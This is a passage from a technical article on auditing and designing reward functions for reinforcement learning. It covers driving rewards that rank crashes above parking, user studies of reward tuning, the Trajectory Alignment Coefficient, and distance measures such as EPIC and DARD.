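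One participant first tried the rewards [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1] and ended with [−5, 15, 5, 100]. With DDQN, the first set led to 138,092 steps without hunger and the second to only 1,031. Dividing the second set by 100 gives [−0.05, 0.15, 0.05, 1], which is close to the first, so most of the drop probably comes from the size of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change how policies rank, but it can ruin learning if the algorithm's other settings stay the same.

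All but one of the participants shaped their rewards, although every available algorithm could learn from the true metric. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), 10 of the 11 people who tuned rewards for a simulated lunar lander also chose dense rewards, which give frequent feedback, over sparse ones. *Leveraging human knowledge in tabular reinforcement learning* (2018) is more favorable to shaping, reporting that designers found it natural and that it sped up learning. The two results are compatible, since fast learning does not guarantee the right policy.

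### A sensible order that gives the wrong policy

In recordings of participants thinking aloud, most (83%) scored the four states by how desirable each one seemed. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time or that it matters how often the agent visits a state. Booth and colleagues consider this the main reason so many of the reward functions were invalid.

One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, that avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger, and that being both hungry and thirsty was worst. The participant therefore chose the rewards [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1]. According to Booth and colleagues, the best policy under this reward function is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the order looks reasonable, since an agent that isn't thirsty is at least ready to eat.

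Adding up the rewards for one round trip shows why. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the greatest distance on the 4 × 4 grid, and the agent is lucky and doesn't get thirsty on the way to the food. Once there, it eats for ten steps on average before it gets thirsty again.

| Part of the trip | Steps | Reward per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Walking to the food | 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
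| Eating while not thirsty | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Eating as thirst returns | 1 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| Walking back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | −1 | −9 |
| **Whole trip** | **29** | | **2.65** |
| **Staying at the water and drinking** | **29** | **0.3** | **8.7** |

Staying at the water earns more than three times as much reward as walking to the food and back, even though the agent never eats and scores 0 on the true metric. The walk back cancels all the reward from eating. If the agent can also become thirsty on the way to the food, the trip earns even less.

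When the food is only three steps away, the same calculation gives the trip 6.85 over 17 steps, compared with 5.1 for drinking, so the trip ranks higher. The order of the four states is the same in both layouts, but the policy changes because the agent spends a different number of steps in each state, which the order doesn't include. The collision penalties in the driving papers have a similar flaw.

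Another participant said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a mistake, because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food. That participant's own reward function, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1], still has this flaw and fails when food and water are far apart.

The study does not show that trial and error caused these mistakes. It had no comparison group that designed rewards without training agents, and someone who scores states by desirability can make the same error on the first attempt. Half the participants noticed an error in a reward function and then changed it, so trial and error also helped some of them. The $10 bonus may have had the opposite effect, because it depended on the agent's performance rather than on whether the reward function was correct.

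The sample and the task limit how far the percentages apply. The participants were volunteers, nearly all students, and they had one hour. A professional team has months, but its reward function also has more terms, and it usually has no true metric to compare against. Booth and colleagues note that their method requires such a metric. The 53% therefore shows that trained people can fail to set only four numbers correctly, but it is not an estimate of the error rate in published work.

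### Comparing algorithms on a tuned reward

Overfitting also matters to readers who never use the reward function. If researchers tune a reward function with algorithm A and then compare A with B on it, A has an unfair advantage. The same problem affects ablation studies, in which researchers remove part of an algorithm to see whether that part helps. If they tuned the reward function with the part in place, performance may fall without it only because the reward function no longer suits the algorithm.

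Driving experiments show how large the effect can be. *CaRL* compares PPO agents trained on two reward functions, its own simple one based on route completion and an older one that sums terms for speed, position and heading. It also varies the batch size, the amount of experience used in each update. The table gives the driving score, which combines route completion with penalties for infractions, averaged over five training runs.

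| Reward function | Batch size 256 | Batch size 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Older, with many terms | 34 | 2 |
| Simple, based on route completion | 21 | 38 |

A team that tested only the smaller batch size would keep the older reward function and then conclude that larger batches ruin learning. A team using the simple reward function would conclude that larger batches help. Each conclusion would be true only for the reward function that team used.

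Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *FastTD3*, saw something similar in walking robots. A reward function tuned for PPO gave a natural gait with PPO, but with their own algorithm, FastTD3, the robot jerked its arms too much for real use. Stronger penalties fixed this, but a robot trained with PPO under the same penalties walked too slowly. They observed this on one robot and didn't compare the rewards systematically. Their main experiments used the PPO-tuned reward, which should have favored PPO if either algorithm, and FastTD3 still took less time than PPO to learn to walk in two sets of simulated tasks. But the jerky arms show that a high return on a reward function tuned for another algorithm doesn't guarantee usable behavior.

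In *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024) trained PPO on a simulated lunar lander with many combinations of reward weights and algorithm settings. The best weight for distance from the landing pad depended strongly on the algorithm's settings, the best weight for speed depended on them less, and the best weight for tilting hardly depended on them at all.

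Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward function twice, once as part of the problem and once as a setting of the learning algorithm. The first version stays fixed and is used to judge every agent. Each algorithm can have its own training reward, and a fair comparison would put the same effort into tuning each one. This matches Knox's advice to keep shaping separate from the true reward and his distinction between two discount factors.

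Booth and colleagues also suggest tuning the training reward and the algorithm's settings together, instead of fixing the reward first. Dierkes and colleagues tested this with an automatic search that scored every agent by a fixed measure of task performance. The table shows two of their four tasks, both with the learning algorithm SAC. A simulated humanoid has to travel as far as possible in the first task, and a robot arm has to wipe dirt off a table in the second.

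| What the search tuned | Humanoid | Wiping |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,273 | 101 |
| Reward weights only | 5,284 | 108 |
| Algorithm settings only | 4,881 | 132 |
| Both | 6,033 | 136 |

Tuning both the reward and the algorithm gave the highest score in each task, though for wiping it added little to tuning the algorithm alone. In the other two tasks, which are easier, tuning both generally did not improve scores further. The search is still trial and error, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes how language models can now run the same loop of writing, testing and revising rewards. This search changes the second kind of reward in Booth and colleagues' scheme, but not the measure of success.

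Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, try to reduce the need for tuning. Their method simultaneously trains one policy on the designer's shaping rewards alone and another on those plus the task reward. Whenever the second policy does worse than the first on the task, the method gives the task reward more weight. Lee and colleagues asked non-experts to write rewards for simulated robots. Standard PPO often failed with these rewards, while the new method matched the performance achieved with experts' rewards. The method still needs a correct task reward, because it uses that reward to check whether the shaping is helping.

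## Measuring how well a reward function agrees with people

Most of the audit's checks are pass-or-fail. They give little help to a designer still tuning a reward function, because two versions can both fail even though one is much closer to what people want. Muslimani and colleagues therefore proposed the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, a score that compares how a person and the reward function rank the same trajectories.

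### How to calculate the score

The person looks at pairs of trajectories, or of lotteries over them, and says which is better or that they are equally good. The auditor then ranks the same pairs by expected return and counts four kinds of pairs:

- P: the person and the reward function agree.
- Q: they rank the pair in opposite orders.
- X₀: only the reward function ties the pair.
- Y₀: only the person ties the pair.

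The score is

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

Kendall's tau-b is a version of Kendall's tau that adjusts for ties. Like tau, it runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

In the earlier example, a successful drive returns 10, a parked car returns 0, and a crash returns −50. A lottery with a 90% chance of a successful drive and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked, although most people would rather stay parked.

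| Pair | Person prefers | Higher return |
|---|---|---|
| Success, lottery | Success | Success |
| Success, parked | Success | Success |
| Success, crash | Success | Success |
| Parked, lottery | Parked | Lottery |
| Parked, crash | Parked | Parked |
| Lottery, crash | Lottery | Lottery |

Five pairs agree and one disagrees, so the score is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. A tie lowers the score less than a reversal does. If the crash returned −90, the lottery would return 0, the same as parking, and the score would be 5/√(6 × 5) = 0.91.

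The person doesn't have to compare every pair, but the method assumes that the answers contain no cycles.

The next table gives the score for three reward functions from the audit, using the corrected crash return for Cai and colleagues. The assumed human ranking, from best to worst, is success, parking, the lottery, and the crash.

| Reward function | Crash, parked, success | With a lottery at 10% crash risk | With a lottery at 3% crash risk |
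|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Isele 2018 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Cai 2019 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |

An agent maximizing Cai and colleagues' reward function would accept a crash risk of up to 3.8% per trip. An auditor would detect this with a lottery that has a 3% crash risk, but not with one that has a 10% risk. The agreement score therefore depends heavily on which trajectories and lotteries the auditor includes.

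### Changes that leave the score alone

A useful score should give the same result for two reward functions that differ only in form. Muslimani and colleagues prove this for two kinds of change in tasks that never end. Multiplying every reward by a positive number and adding a constant does not change the score, because all expected returns change in the same way.

Potential-based shaping also has no effect as long as the two members of each pair have the same distribution of starting states, because it lowers each expected return by the average potential of the starting state. Suppose one trajectory starts in state A and returns 5, while another starts in state B and returns 3. With a potential of 10 in A and 0 in B, the returns become −5 and 3, and the order reverses. Muslimani and colleagues prove that some potential can reverse the order whenever the starting distributions differ.

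Adding a constant to the reward is not guaranteed to leave the score unchanged when drives end at a crash. In the earlier example, subtracting 0.1 per step made a crash rank above a parked car again. The score on that pair would fall from 1 to −1, as it should, because the ranking has changed.

### Choosing between two reward functions

Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the score helps people who work with reinforcement learning choose between reward functions. Each of 11 participants studied 12 trajectories from the Hungry-Thirsty task and a domain expert's ranking of them. The participants then repeatedly chose between two reward functions under three conditions. In one they saw only the reward functions, in another they also saw the scores, and in the third they saw the scores and a chart comparing the rankings. A choice counted as correct if agents trained on the chosen reward function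 did better at avoiding hunger.

| | Reward functions only | With scores | With scores and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported workload, from 1 to 7 | 3.19 | 1.96 | 1.83 |
| Correct choices | 65% | 93% | 95% |

Muslimani and colleagues summarize these results as a 1.5-fold reduction in workload and a 41% increase in the success rate. The averages in the table give slightly larger ratios. Nine of the 11 participants (82%) found the information most useful in a condition that included the score. Participants took about half as long with the scores alone, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The time comparison also leaves out the time an expert would need to rank the trajectories.

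A sample of 11 can support the claim that the score helped with these choices, because the improvement was large and every participant worked under all three conditions, so differences between people do not distort the comparison. The sample is too small to estimate the size of the benefit elsewhere. For example, 9 out of 11 is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 48% to 98%.

The design also favored the score. The "expert" ranking was based on the number of steps without hunger, which also determined which choices were correct. In 11 of the 12 pairs of reward functions, agents trained on the worse one averaged fewer than two steps without hunger at the end of training, compared with 30 to 52 for the better one. Participants were therefore mostly separating reward functions that worked from ones that barely worked. Without the score, they still got about a third of the choices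 wrong, which shows how hard it is to judge a reward function by reading it.

### Tuning weights with the score

In the follow-up from January 2026, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, 11 practitioners had to set the weights themselves for a simulated lunar lander with eight reward terms. One of the paper's authors acted as the expert and judged 148 pairs of video clips, and participants saw 15 of those pairs.

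After each change to their reward function, five participants saw the returns of both trajectories in each pair. The other six also saw the score. The experimenters then trained agents on each participant's final reward function and counted landings on the target pad.

The group with the score averaged 63% successful landings, and the group without it averaged 20%. Reported workload was also lower, at 2.8 on a scale of 1 to 7 compared with 4.1. Tuning was still slow, with an average of 44 attempts with the score and 50 without it. The individual results show how uncertain the averages are:

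| Who set the weights | Score | Landings on the pad |
|---|---|---|
| Participant with score | 0.81 | 99% |
| Participant with score | 0.76 | 100% |
| Participant with score | 0.75 | 60% |
| Participant with score | 0.73 | 17% |
| Participant without score | 0.68 | 0% |
| Participant without score | 0.64 | 99% |
| Participant with score | 0.62 | 100% |
| Simulator's default | 0.62 | 100% |
| Participant without score | 0.61 | 0% |
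| Participant with score | 0.42 | 0% |
| Participant without score | 0.41 | 0% |
| Participant without score | 0.24 | 0% |

The 20% average comes entirely from one person. The difference in landings was barely significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.04), and a two-sided test would have given about 0.08. The study is therefore weaker evidence than the first one, although its task is closer to real reward design.

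The table also shows that a higher score does not guarantee a better agent. The reward function that scored 0.73 gave 1,000 for a safe landing and nothing otherwise. It ranked most pairs correctly but offered an agent little to learn from before its first landing. The default reward scored only 0.62 but led to a landing every time. Some of the expert's judgments compared two failures, such as a quick crash and a long hover before a crash, and these count as much toward the score as comparisons between a landing and a crash.

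### Training a reward function to raise the score

The second half of the follow-up replaces manual tuning with learning. The original score is hard to use for this, because it stays constant under small changes to the weights and then jumps when a pair changes order. The paper therefore introduces a smooth version called Soft-TAC:

average of y × tanh(α(G(τ₁) − G(τ₂)))

Here y is 1 if the person prefers τ₁ and −1 if they prefer τ₂. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and α controls how steeply. As α grows, Soft-TAC approaches the original score for pairs without ties.

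Cross-entropy, the usual training method, keeps increasing its penalty as a reward function contradicts a label more confidently, so a few wrong labels can have a large influence. Soft-TAC's penalty levels off. In a toy example with one wrong label out of five, Soft-TAC raised the reward function's single weight to about 2.3, while cross-entropy barely increased it.

Two theorems describe the limit as α goes to infinity. If some available reward function matches every correct label, the best reward functions under Soft-TAC are exactly those that match every correct label. Random errors in the labels do not change the best solution as long as each label is more likely to be right than wrong. The experiments used α = 1, so the theorems do not strictly apply to them.

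| Task and measure | Soft-TAC | Cross-entropy | Default reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander, landings on the pad | 70% | 50% | 100% |
| Robot arm reaching a target, return | −23.3 | −30.6 | −3.5 |
| Hopping robot, return | 1,011 | 991 | 2,540 |
| Gran Turismo 7, lap time | 270.7 s | 277.7 s | 276.0 s |

Soft-TAC had the better average in every task, but only the racing result was statistically significant. In the first three tasks, the default reward did much better than either learned reward.

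For the racing result, the experimenters labeled 1,429 pairs automatically by lap time and let training adjust only the weight on progress. Soft-TAC set this weight to about 7 and cross-entropy to about 0.5. Both reward functions scored about 0.97 on the original coefficient, near the top of the scale, although their agents' lap times differed by seven seconds.

In another experiment, people ranked recorded races from most aggressive to most timid, and training adjusted the weights on overtaking and collisions. Agents trained with Soft-TAC to be aggressive averaged 24 collisions per race, compared with nine under the default reward, but they did not overtake more or finish higher. Timid agents averaged one collision, compared with 4.4 under the default.

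The timid reward functions scored about −0.27, so they contradicted most of the preferences used to train them. This is probably because training could not set the overtaking weight below zero, so the functions could not penalize overtaking directly. The agents still drove timidly, another case where the score did not predict the resulting behavior.

### Distances between reward functions

Earlier measures compare one reward function with another instead of with a person's ranking. Gleave and colleagues proposed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. It first converts each reward function to a standard form:

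C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The average is over randomly chosen states S and S′ and actions A, and it removes potential-based shaping. If shaping raises the reward for arriving in s′, for example, it lowers the average reward for leaving s′ by enough to cancel the change. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a sample of transitions, which are single steps from one state to the next. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), so it is 0 for equivalent reward functions and 1 for opposite ones.

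EPIC can detect differences between reward functions that don't show up in a trained agent's behavior. Gleave and colleagues compared two reward functions for a small grid. Both led to the same best route when every move worked as intended, but the EPIC distance between them was 0.27, because one of them made a safer route best if the agent could slip off a cliff.

A small distance also limits regret, which is how much return an agent loses by optimizing one reward function when the other is correct. For optimal policies, regret is at most

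16K‖R‖₂ × distance / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖₂ measures the typical size of the correct rewards and K is larger when the sample covers the optimal policies' transitions poorly. The guarantee can be very loose. For a task with 64 states, six actions, uniform sampling and γ = 0.99, the factor multiplying the distance can reach about 39 million times the typical reward.

*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) points out that an exact calculation needs every transition, which is feasible only in small environments. EPIC also evaluates impossible transitions, such as a robot jumping across a room in one step. A reward function learned from data can give meaningless values for these. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* therefore introduces the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, or DARD, which uses a model of the environment to choose transitions that are close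 to possible. The table compares the two distances for a simulated robot arm:

| Learned reward function | EPIC distance from true reward | DARD distance from true reward | True return of trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from numerical labels | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

EPIC puts the worse reward function closer to the true reward, while DARD ranks the two correctly. But DARD works poorly when all nearby transitions have similar rewards, as they often do with short time steps and smooth reward functions. This could be a problem for driving rewards based mainly on speed or progress, because the time steps are often a tenth of a second.

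*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances that are zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies alike, and proves that these distances give upper and lower bounds on the worst possible regret. Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random tasks, one of these distances correlated with regret at 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD. But estimates in larger tasks can be far off. For a robot arm, the estimated distance between a reward function and a shaped version of it was about 0.90, although the true distance was 0. The estimates still put four altered reward functions in the expected order.

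All these distances need a reference reward function. To test a learning method, researchers can choose a known reward and measure how well the method recovers it. Gleave and colleagues say that such a comparison is rarely possible outside benchmarks. In an audit, the published reward function is usually the only formal description of the task, and if the auditor had a correct reward function, the designer could use it instead. An auditor could measure the distance between two published reward functions for CARLA, but a large distance would not show which was wrong.

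### Testing whether an agent is aligned

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) look for a short "driver's test" that a person could give to any agent. They call an agent aligned if its policy is optimal, or close to optimal, under the person's reward function. Depending on the version of the test, the person asks for the agent's reward weights, its preferences between trajectories, or its actions in particular states.

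Their exact test assumes that the agent acts optimally under its own reward function and that both reward functions are weighted sums of the same features. Each case in which one action is better than another then gives an inequality that the agent's weights must satisfy. The test keeps only the inequalities that the others do not imply.

In one grid task, the person's reward function gives 50 for the goal, −1 for an ordinary cell and −50 for water. Two questions are enough to test whether an agent agrees with the person. One checks that the agent would rather reach the goal than cross more ordinary cells, and the other checks that it prefers ordinary cells to water.

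Brown and colleagues used preferences, instead of a known reward function, to build tests for a driving simulation. With preferences from a simulated person, the best tests were 100% accurate, and one of them needed only six questions. A pilot with real human preferences reached 72% accuracy.

This kind of test checks only optimal behavior. Even the seven driving reward functions that rank a crash above staying parked could pass if the car could always arrive safely, because they rank a successful drive highest. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient would count their misranking of the crash and the parked car if both were among the trajectories.

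| Method | What it takes as input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Audit's ranking test | A reward function and a pair that people agree on | Pass or fail |
| Trajectory Alignment Coefficient | A reward function, a discount factor and a person's preferences | −1 to 1 |
| EPIC | Two reward functions, a discount factor and sampled states, actions and transitions | 0 to 1 |
| DARD | The same, plus a model of the environment | 0 to 1 |
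| Alignment verification | A person's reward function or preferences, and the agent's answers | Pass or fail |

### Whose preferences, and which trajectories

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient relies on someone's preferences instead of a correct reward function, so it is only as good as those preferences. The aggressive racing reward functions scored 0.77 even though they barely penalized collisions, because the rankings favored aggressive driving. A pedestrian's preferences would presumably have given a very different result. If two people disagree about a pair, no reward function can score 1 for both. Both papers on the coefficient leave combining several experts' preferences to future work.

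The choice of trajectories is just as important. Muslimani and colleagues recommend a varied set and took theirs from partly trained agents with low, medium and high performance. To see how many trajectories were enough, they scored 54 reward functions on small sets and on a set of 1,200. Rankings based on 12 trajectories had an average Kendall correlation of 0.83 with the ranking based on 1,200, so about one in 12 pairs of reward functions changed order. With 25 trajectories, the correlation rose to 0.93.

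This test shows that a small sample can stand in for a larger one from the same source, but both samples can miss the same behavior. Gleave and colleagues demonstrated the problem for distances with a reward function called Mirage. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one distant spot, where it gives more than the real goal does. The table compares it with a harmless reward function learned from numerical labels:

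| Source of the sampled transitions | Distance of Mirage from true reward | Distance of learned reward from true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.017 | 0.036 |
| Expert agent | 0.00005 | 0.034 |
| Mixture of both | 0.397 | 0.026 |

Random actions rarely reach the distant spot, and the expert has no reason to go there, so Mirage looks better than the learned reward in both samples, and its flaw shows up only in the mixture. An agent trained on Mirage had a true return of −30.4, compared with −5.5 for one trained on the learned reward.

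A set of recorded drives could miss the audit's main finding because it might not include a car that stayed parked. Knox and colleagues found the flaw because they deliberately included one. Auditors can add such cases by hand, along with lotteries at several levels of risk and any loopholes they suspect.

Even a well-chosen set can produce a misleading score, because every pair counts equally and one dangerous mistake can lower the score less than several minor ones. Suppose a person ranks ten good drives above a parked car and the parked car above a crash, which makes 66 pairs. A reward function whose only mistake is ranking the crash above the parked car scores (65 − 1)/66 = 0.97. Another ranks the crash last but reverses five pairs of almost equally good drives, and it scores (61 − 5)/66 = 0.85.

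A list of the pairs on which the reward function and people disagree would show this. The chart in Muslimani and colleagues' study served a similar purpose, and 73% of participants liked the condition that included it best. An auditor can also choose the pairs where a mistake would be unacceptable, such as the crash and the parked car, and fail any reward function that gets one of them wrong, whatever its score.

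## How far the checks have been adopted

If a paper gives its reward coefficients, an auditor can calculate the returns of a crash and a parked car in a few minutes. But a paper can cite Knox and colleagues' audit without running any of its checks, so citations are a poor measure of how many researchers check their own reward functions. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), for example, Abouelazm and colleagues summarize the audit's findings on risk tolerance and preference orderings and write that a large survey confirmed them. Three of the same five researchers wrote that survey, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They sorted the terms of published driving rewards into categories and criticized them, but didn't calculate the return of any drive, so the review supports some of the audit's general complaints without repeating its checks. Their sample also includes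 at least four of the audit's ten focus papers, those by Dosovitskiy, Isele, Liang and Cai and their colleagues.

### What the 2024 review found

The reviewers divided reward terms into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules, and found no industry standards that define these categories well enough for use in a reward function. They list 12 papers whose safety term is a fixed penalty for any collision, so a bump at low speed counts the same as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. Nine papers have no term for comfort. The reviewers also criticize reward functions for consistently leaving out fuel and other costs, and the audit likewise found that none of the ten focus papers has a direct term for fuel.

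Most of the papers in the review add up their reward terms without separate weights. The numbers inside the terms already act as weights, although the reviewers argue that a plain sum gives safety the same weight as progress. For example, Isele and colleagues' reward function is a plain sum that gives −10 for a collision and +1 for arrival. The reviewers also count Cai and colleagues' reward function as a plain sum, so both reward functions that pass the audit's ranking test belong to the group they criticize. They list the CARLA reward function, which fails the test by a wide margin, among those with weights. An auditor can tell little from a reward function's form about how it ranks drives, and so has to calculate returns.

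The reviewers recommend a collision penalty that depends on severity and a continuous term for risk, such as the time left before a collision if nobody changes course. Without the risk term, they argue, a near miss scores the same as a safe drive. The audit's first check would flag the risk term as shaping, because it rewards a way of driving. The term may also count the same harm twice, as a risk and again as a crash. A designer could defend it as a measure of the passengers' fright, but would then have to set its size to match that fright.

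The reviewers looked for comprehensive frameworks for validating reward functions and found only the audit's eight checks. This suggests that few others had worked on the problem by 2024, three years after the audit's preprint. It doesn't show how many researchers had checked their own reward functions without reporting it, or what has happened since.

They also say the eight checks are hard to carry out by hand in a domain as complex as driving, and give the example of searching for behavior that a reward function encourages by mistake. The criticism is fair for that check, but it doesn't apply to the ranking test, which needs only two returns, or to the indifference point, which needs three.

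### The ranking test on recent reward functions

*CaRL*, the 2025 driving planner that learns mainly from route completion, is a good candidate for the test because the paper's appendix gives the full reward function. In CARLA, a full route is worth 100 points and a collision subtracts 1. The episode ends without a penalty if the car stands still for 90 seconds. Without discounting or deductions for lesser faults, the three returns are:

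- Crash halfway: 50 − 1 = 49
- Parked car: 0
- Successful drive: 100

The reward function gives the crash a higher return than staying parked, and the collision penalty would have to exceed 50 to change this. On a 1-kilometer training route, the reward for 10 meters of progress offsets the penalty. The assumption about lesser faults makes little difference. The car loses half its progress reward once a collision is less than a second away, but at 60 km/h this lowers the return of the crash by less than 1 point.

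The designers kept the penalty small on purpose, so that an agent that still drives badly would not lose points for setting off. They rely on ending the episode to discourage collisions, which works only if the car could otherwise have continued. Suppose an obstacle blocks the road halfway, and the car can either wait until the episode ends or try to squeeze past. Waiting returns 50, crashing 49, and getting past and finishing 100. The indifference point is

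p = (50 − 49) / (100 − 49) = 0.02

The reward function therefore favors the attempt even if it ends in a crash about 98 times out of 100.

The same team trained the planner in nuPlan, a simulator that replays recorded traffic in 15-second scenes. There the reward function passes by a small margin. A nuPlan scene continues after the car has finished its route, and the team found that agents drove aggressively to make quick progress and took less care to avoid collisions. To counter this, the team added a bonus for every moment the episode continues. Over a whole scene, the bonus is worth 60 points and progress 40. A car that stays parked returns 60, while one that crashes halfway through both the route and the scene returns 0.4 × 49 + 30 = 49.6. But if the car moves at a steady pace and would finish exactly on time, any crash after about 9.1 seconds ranks above staying parked.

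Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving*, trained an agent that practices partly inside its own learned model of the road. Their reward function gives 1 per unit of progress along the lane and up to 0.1 per step for speed. It subtracts up to 1 per lane width of distance from the center at each step, and 40 for a collision or for leaving the road. The paper doesn't give the length of the route or the reward for finishing it. If progress is in meters and the car stays in the center of its lane, a car that crashes after d meters earns at least d − 40 and a parked car earns 0, so any crash after the first 40 meters scores higher than staying parked.

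Li and colleagues' results show the same problem without an assumption about the route. One version of their agent, which used only camera images, finished 17% of its drives but had an average return of 176.5, far more than the reward function would give a car parked in the center of its lane.

To compare planners, *CaRL* also rebuilt the reward function of Think2Drive, a 2024 planner, and had to infer some details of its training. This reward function gives 1 per meter traveled and up to 1 per decision for driving at a target speed. A collision subtracts 1 plus the car's speed in meters per second. The calculation below assumes ten decisions per second, a speed limit of 30 km/h, a target speed of 80% of the limit, and no penalties for steering or leaving the route. The parked car waits 100 seconds, and then the episode ends.

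The table lists the four results. The figures for Li and colleagues and for Think2Drive use the audit's assumption of a 1-kilometer route. The table omits Li and colleagues' speed reward, which would only raise the return of the crash.

| Reward function | Crash halfway | Parked car | Successful drive | Collision penalty | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL, in CARLA | 49 | 0 | 100 | 1 | 50 |
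| CaRL, in nuPlan | 49.6 | 60 | 100 | 0.4 | None needed |
| Li 2026 | 460 | 0 | 1,000 plus a bonus | 40 | 500 |
| Think2Drive, rebuilt | 1,242 | 111 | 2,501 | 7.7 | 1,139 |

Three of the four fail, so the flaw did not disappear after the audit. The sample is too small to estimate how common the flaw is in recent driving research, and it provides no evidence about reward functions in medicine, energy or traffic control.

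This may be partly because researchers copy designs that work. Toromanoff and colleagues' reward function, one of the seven that failed in the audit, rewards the car for staying close to a desired speed, position and heading. According to *CaRL*, this became the dominant design among the leading reinforcement learning methods in CARLA, and Think2Drive follows it.

The team did examine other people's reward functions in much the same way as the audit. They point out that one earlier reward function penalized collisions and leaving the road but did not reward progress, so in traffic that reacts to the car, the best policy would be never to move. They also found a loophole in the reward function of Roach, an older planner whose design resembles Toromanoff and colleagues'. The desired speed at a red light is 0, so a waiting car keeps receiving the full speed reward. Some agents learned to stay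 put when the light turned green and wait for the next red.

The rebuilt Think2Drive reward can give a car a strong incentive to wait at red lights. The car earns 10 points per second there, so 100 seconds of waiting is worth as much as the distance reward for a kilometer.

A reward function that fails the ranking test can still produce the better driver. In CARLA, the new planner had a driving score of 64, compared with 22 for Roach, and its rate of collisions with other vehicles was 0.36, against Roach's 2.42. It also trained on 30 times as much experience, so the reward function explains only part of the improvement. But a team that sees results like these has little reason to worry about failing the test.

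### Ranking the objectives

Abouelazm and colleagues rank their objectives instead of adding them into a single sum. The order is safety, risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort. A crash that is certain to happen then ranks below staying parked, however much progress the car makes first, as long as the difference in safety exceeds the tolerance. The next table shows their results at intersections in the densest traffic for a standard agent trained on a weighted sum and two agents with ranked objectives.

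| Agent | Runs with a collision | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 54% | 43% |
| Ranked, looser tolerance (0.4) | 51% | 46% |
| Ranked, stricter tolerance (0.2) | 35% | 64% |

Ranking the objectives hardly helped with the looser tolerance. Most of the improvement came from the stricter one, so the tolerance needs as much scrutiny as a collision penalty would. The order of the objectives needs checking too. Lane keeping, which is a way of driving, ranks here above progress, which is an outcome, so a car behind a broken-down truck might wait when it could safely go around.

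Abouelazm and colleagues judged their agents mainly by how often they succeeded, collided or left the road, and by how far they got along the route. The best agent drove better than the alternatives by these measures, but still collided in about a third of its runs. The measures don't show whether people would agree with the trade-offs the agent made.

### Searching for bad rankings automatically

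*Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Gu, 2024) acts on the reviewers' call for automatic validation. In model checking, a program searches every possible run of a formal model for violations of a rule. Unlike the audit's ranking test, it doesn't depend on a person to think of the right pair of trajectories.

Gu wrote a car's reward function as an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them. While the car drives normally, its rewards for safety, progress and comfort all rise. When it gets too close to an obstacle, it enters an unsafe state, in which the safety reward falls and the other two stop rising. The designer can then have a program check, for example, that the weighted total of the three rewards is never positive in the unsafe state. If the program finds a run that breaks this rule, it returns that run, and the designer can correct the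 weights.

Gu tested the method on one scenario, a left turn at an intersection. The checks on the reward took less than 20 seconds on a laptop. In earlier experiments with the same tool, the time for a similar exhaustive search grew exponentially with the length of the drive, so the checks could be too slow for longer drives.

The checks also cover only the rules and the model that the designer supplies. Gu used them to choose the weights for an ordinary reward function:

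10 × safe + (5 + 100 × goal) × progress + comfort

Each of the four variables is 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. A car that waits comfortably at a safe distance scores 10 + 1 = 11. A car that moves into the goal area while too close to an obstacle scores 105 + 1 = 106. The goal bonus can therefore outweigh safety, which the automaton's rule was meant to prevent.

The automaton also has a flaw, because a collision can raise the safety reward. In Gu's example, a collision divides the safety reward by a large number such as 100, so a reward that has already fallen to −50 rises to −0.5. Gu notes that the collision rule becomes unnecessary if a separate safety shield, which blocks dangerous actions during training, prevents all collisions, but the shield would then be protecting the car from a mistake in the reward function.

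### Reward functions written by language models

Language models can now write many candidate reward functions in the time a person takes to write one, which makes a quick check before training more useful. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) built such a check into the system they describe in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*. Peter Stone, one of the audit's five authors, was on the team.

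The system works in rounds:

1. A language model writes a batch of reward functions from a short description of how the agent should race.
2. The system scores each one with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient and keeps only the best.
3. It trains an agent on each remaining reward function.
4. A vision-language model, which can interpret video as well as text, compares the agents in pairs and picks the better driver each time.
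5. A person comments on the overall winner, and the next round starts from that agent's reward function and the comments.

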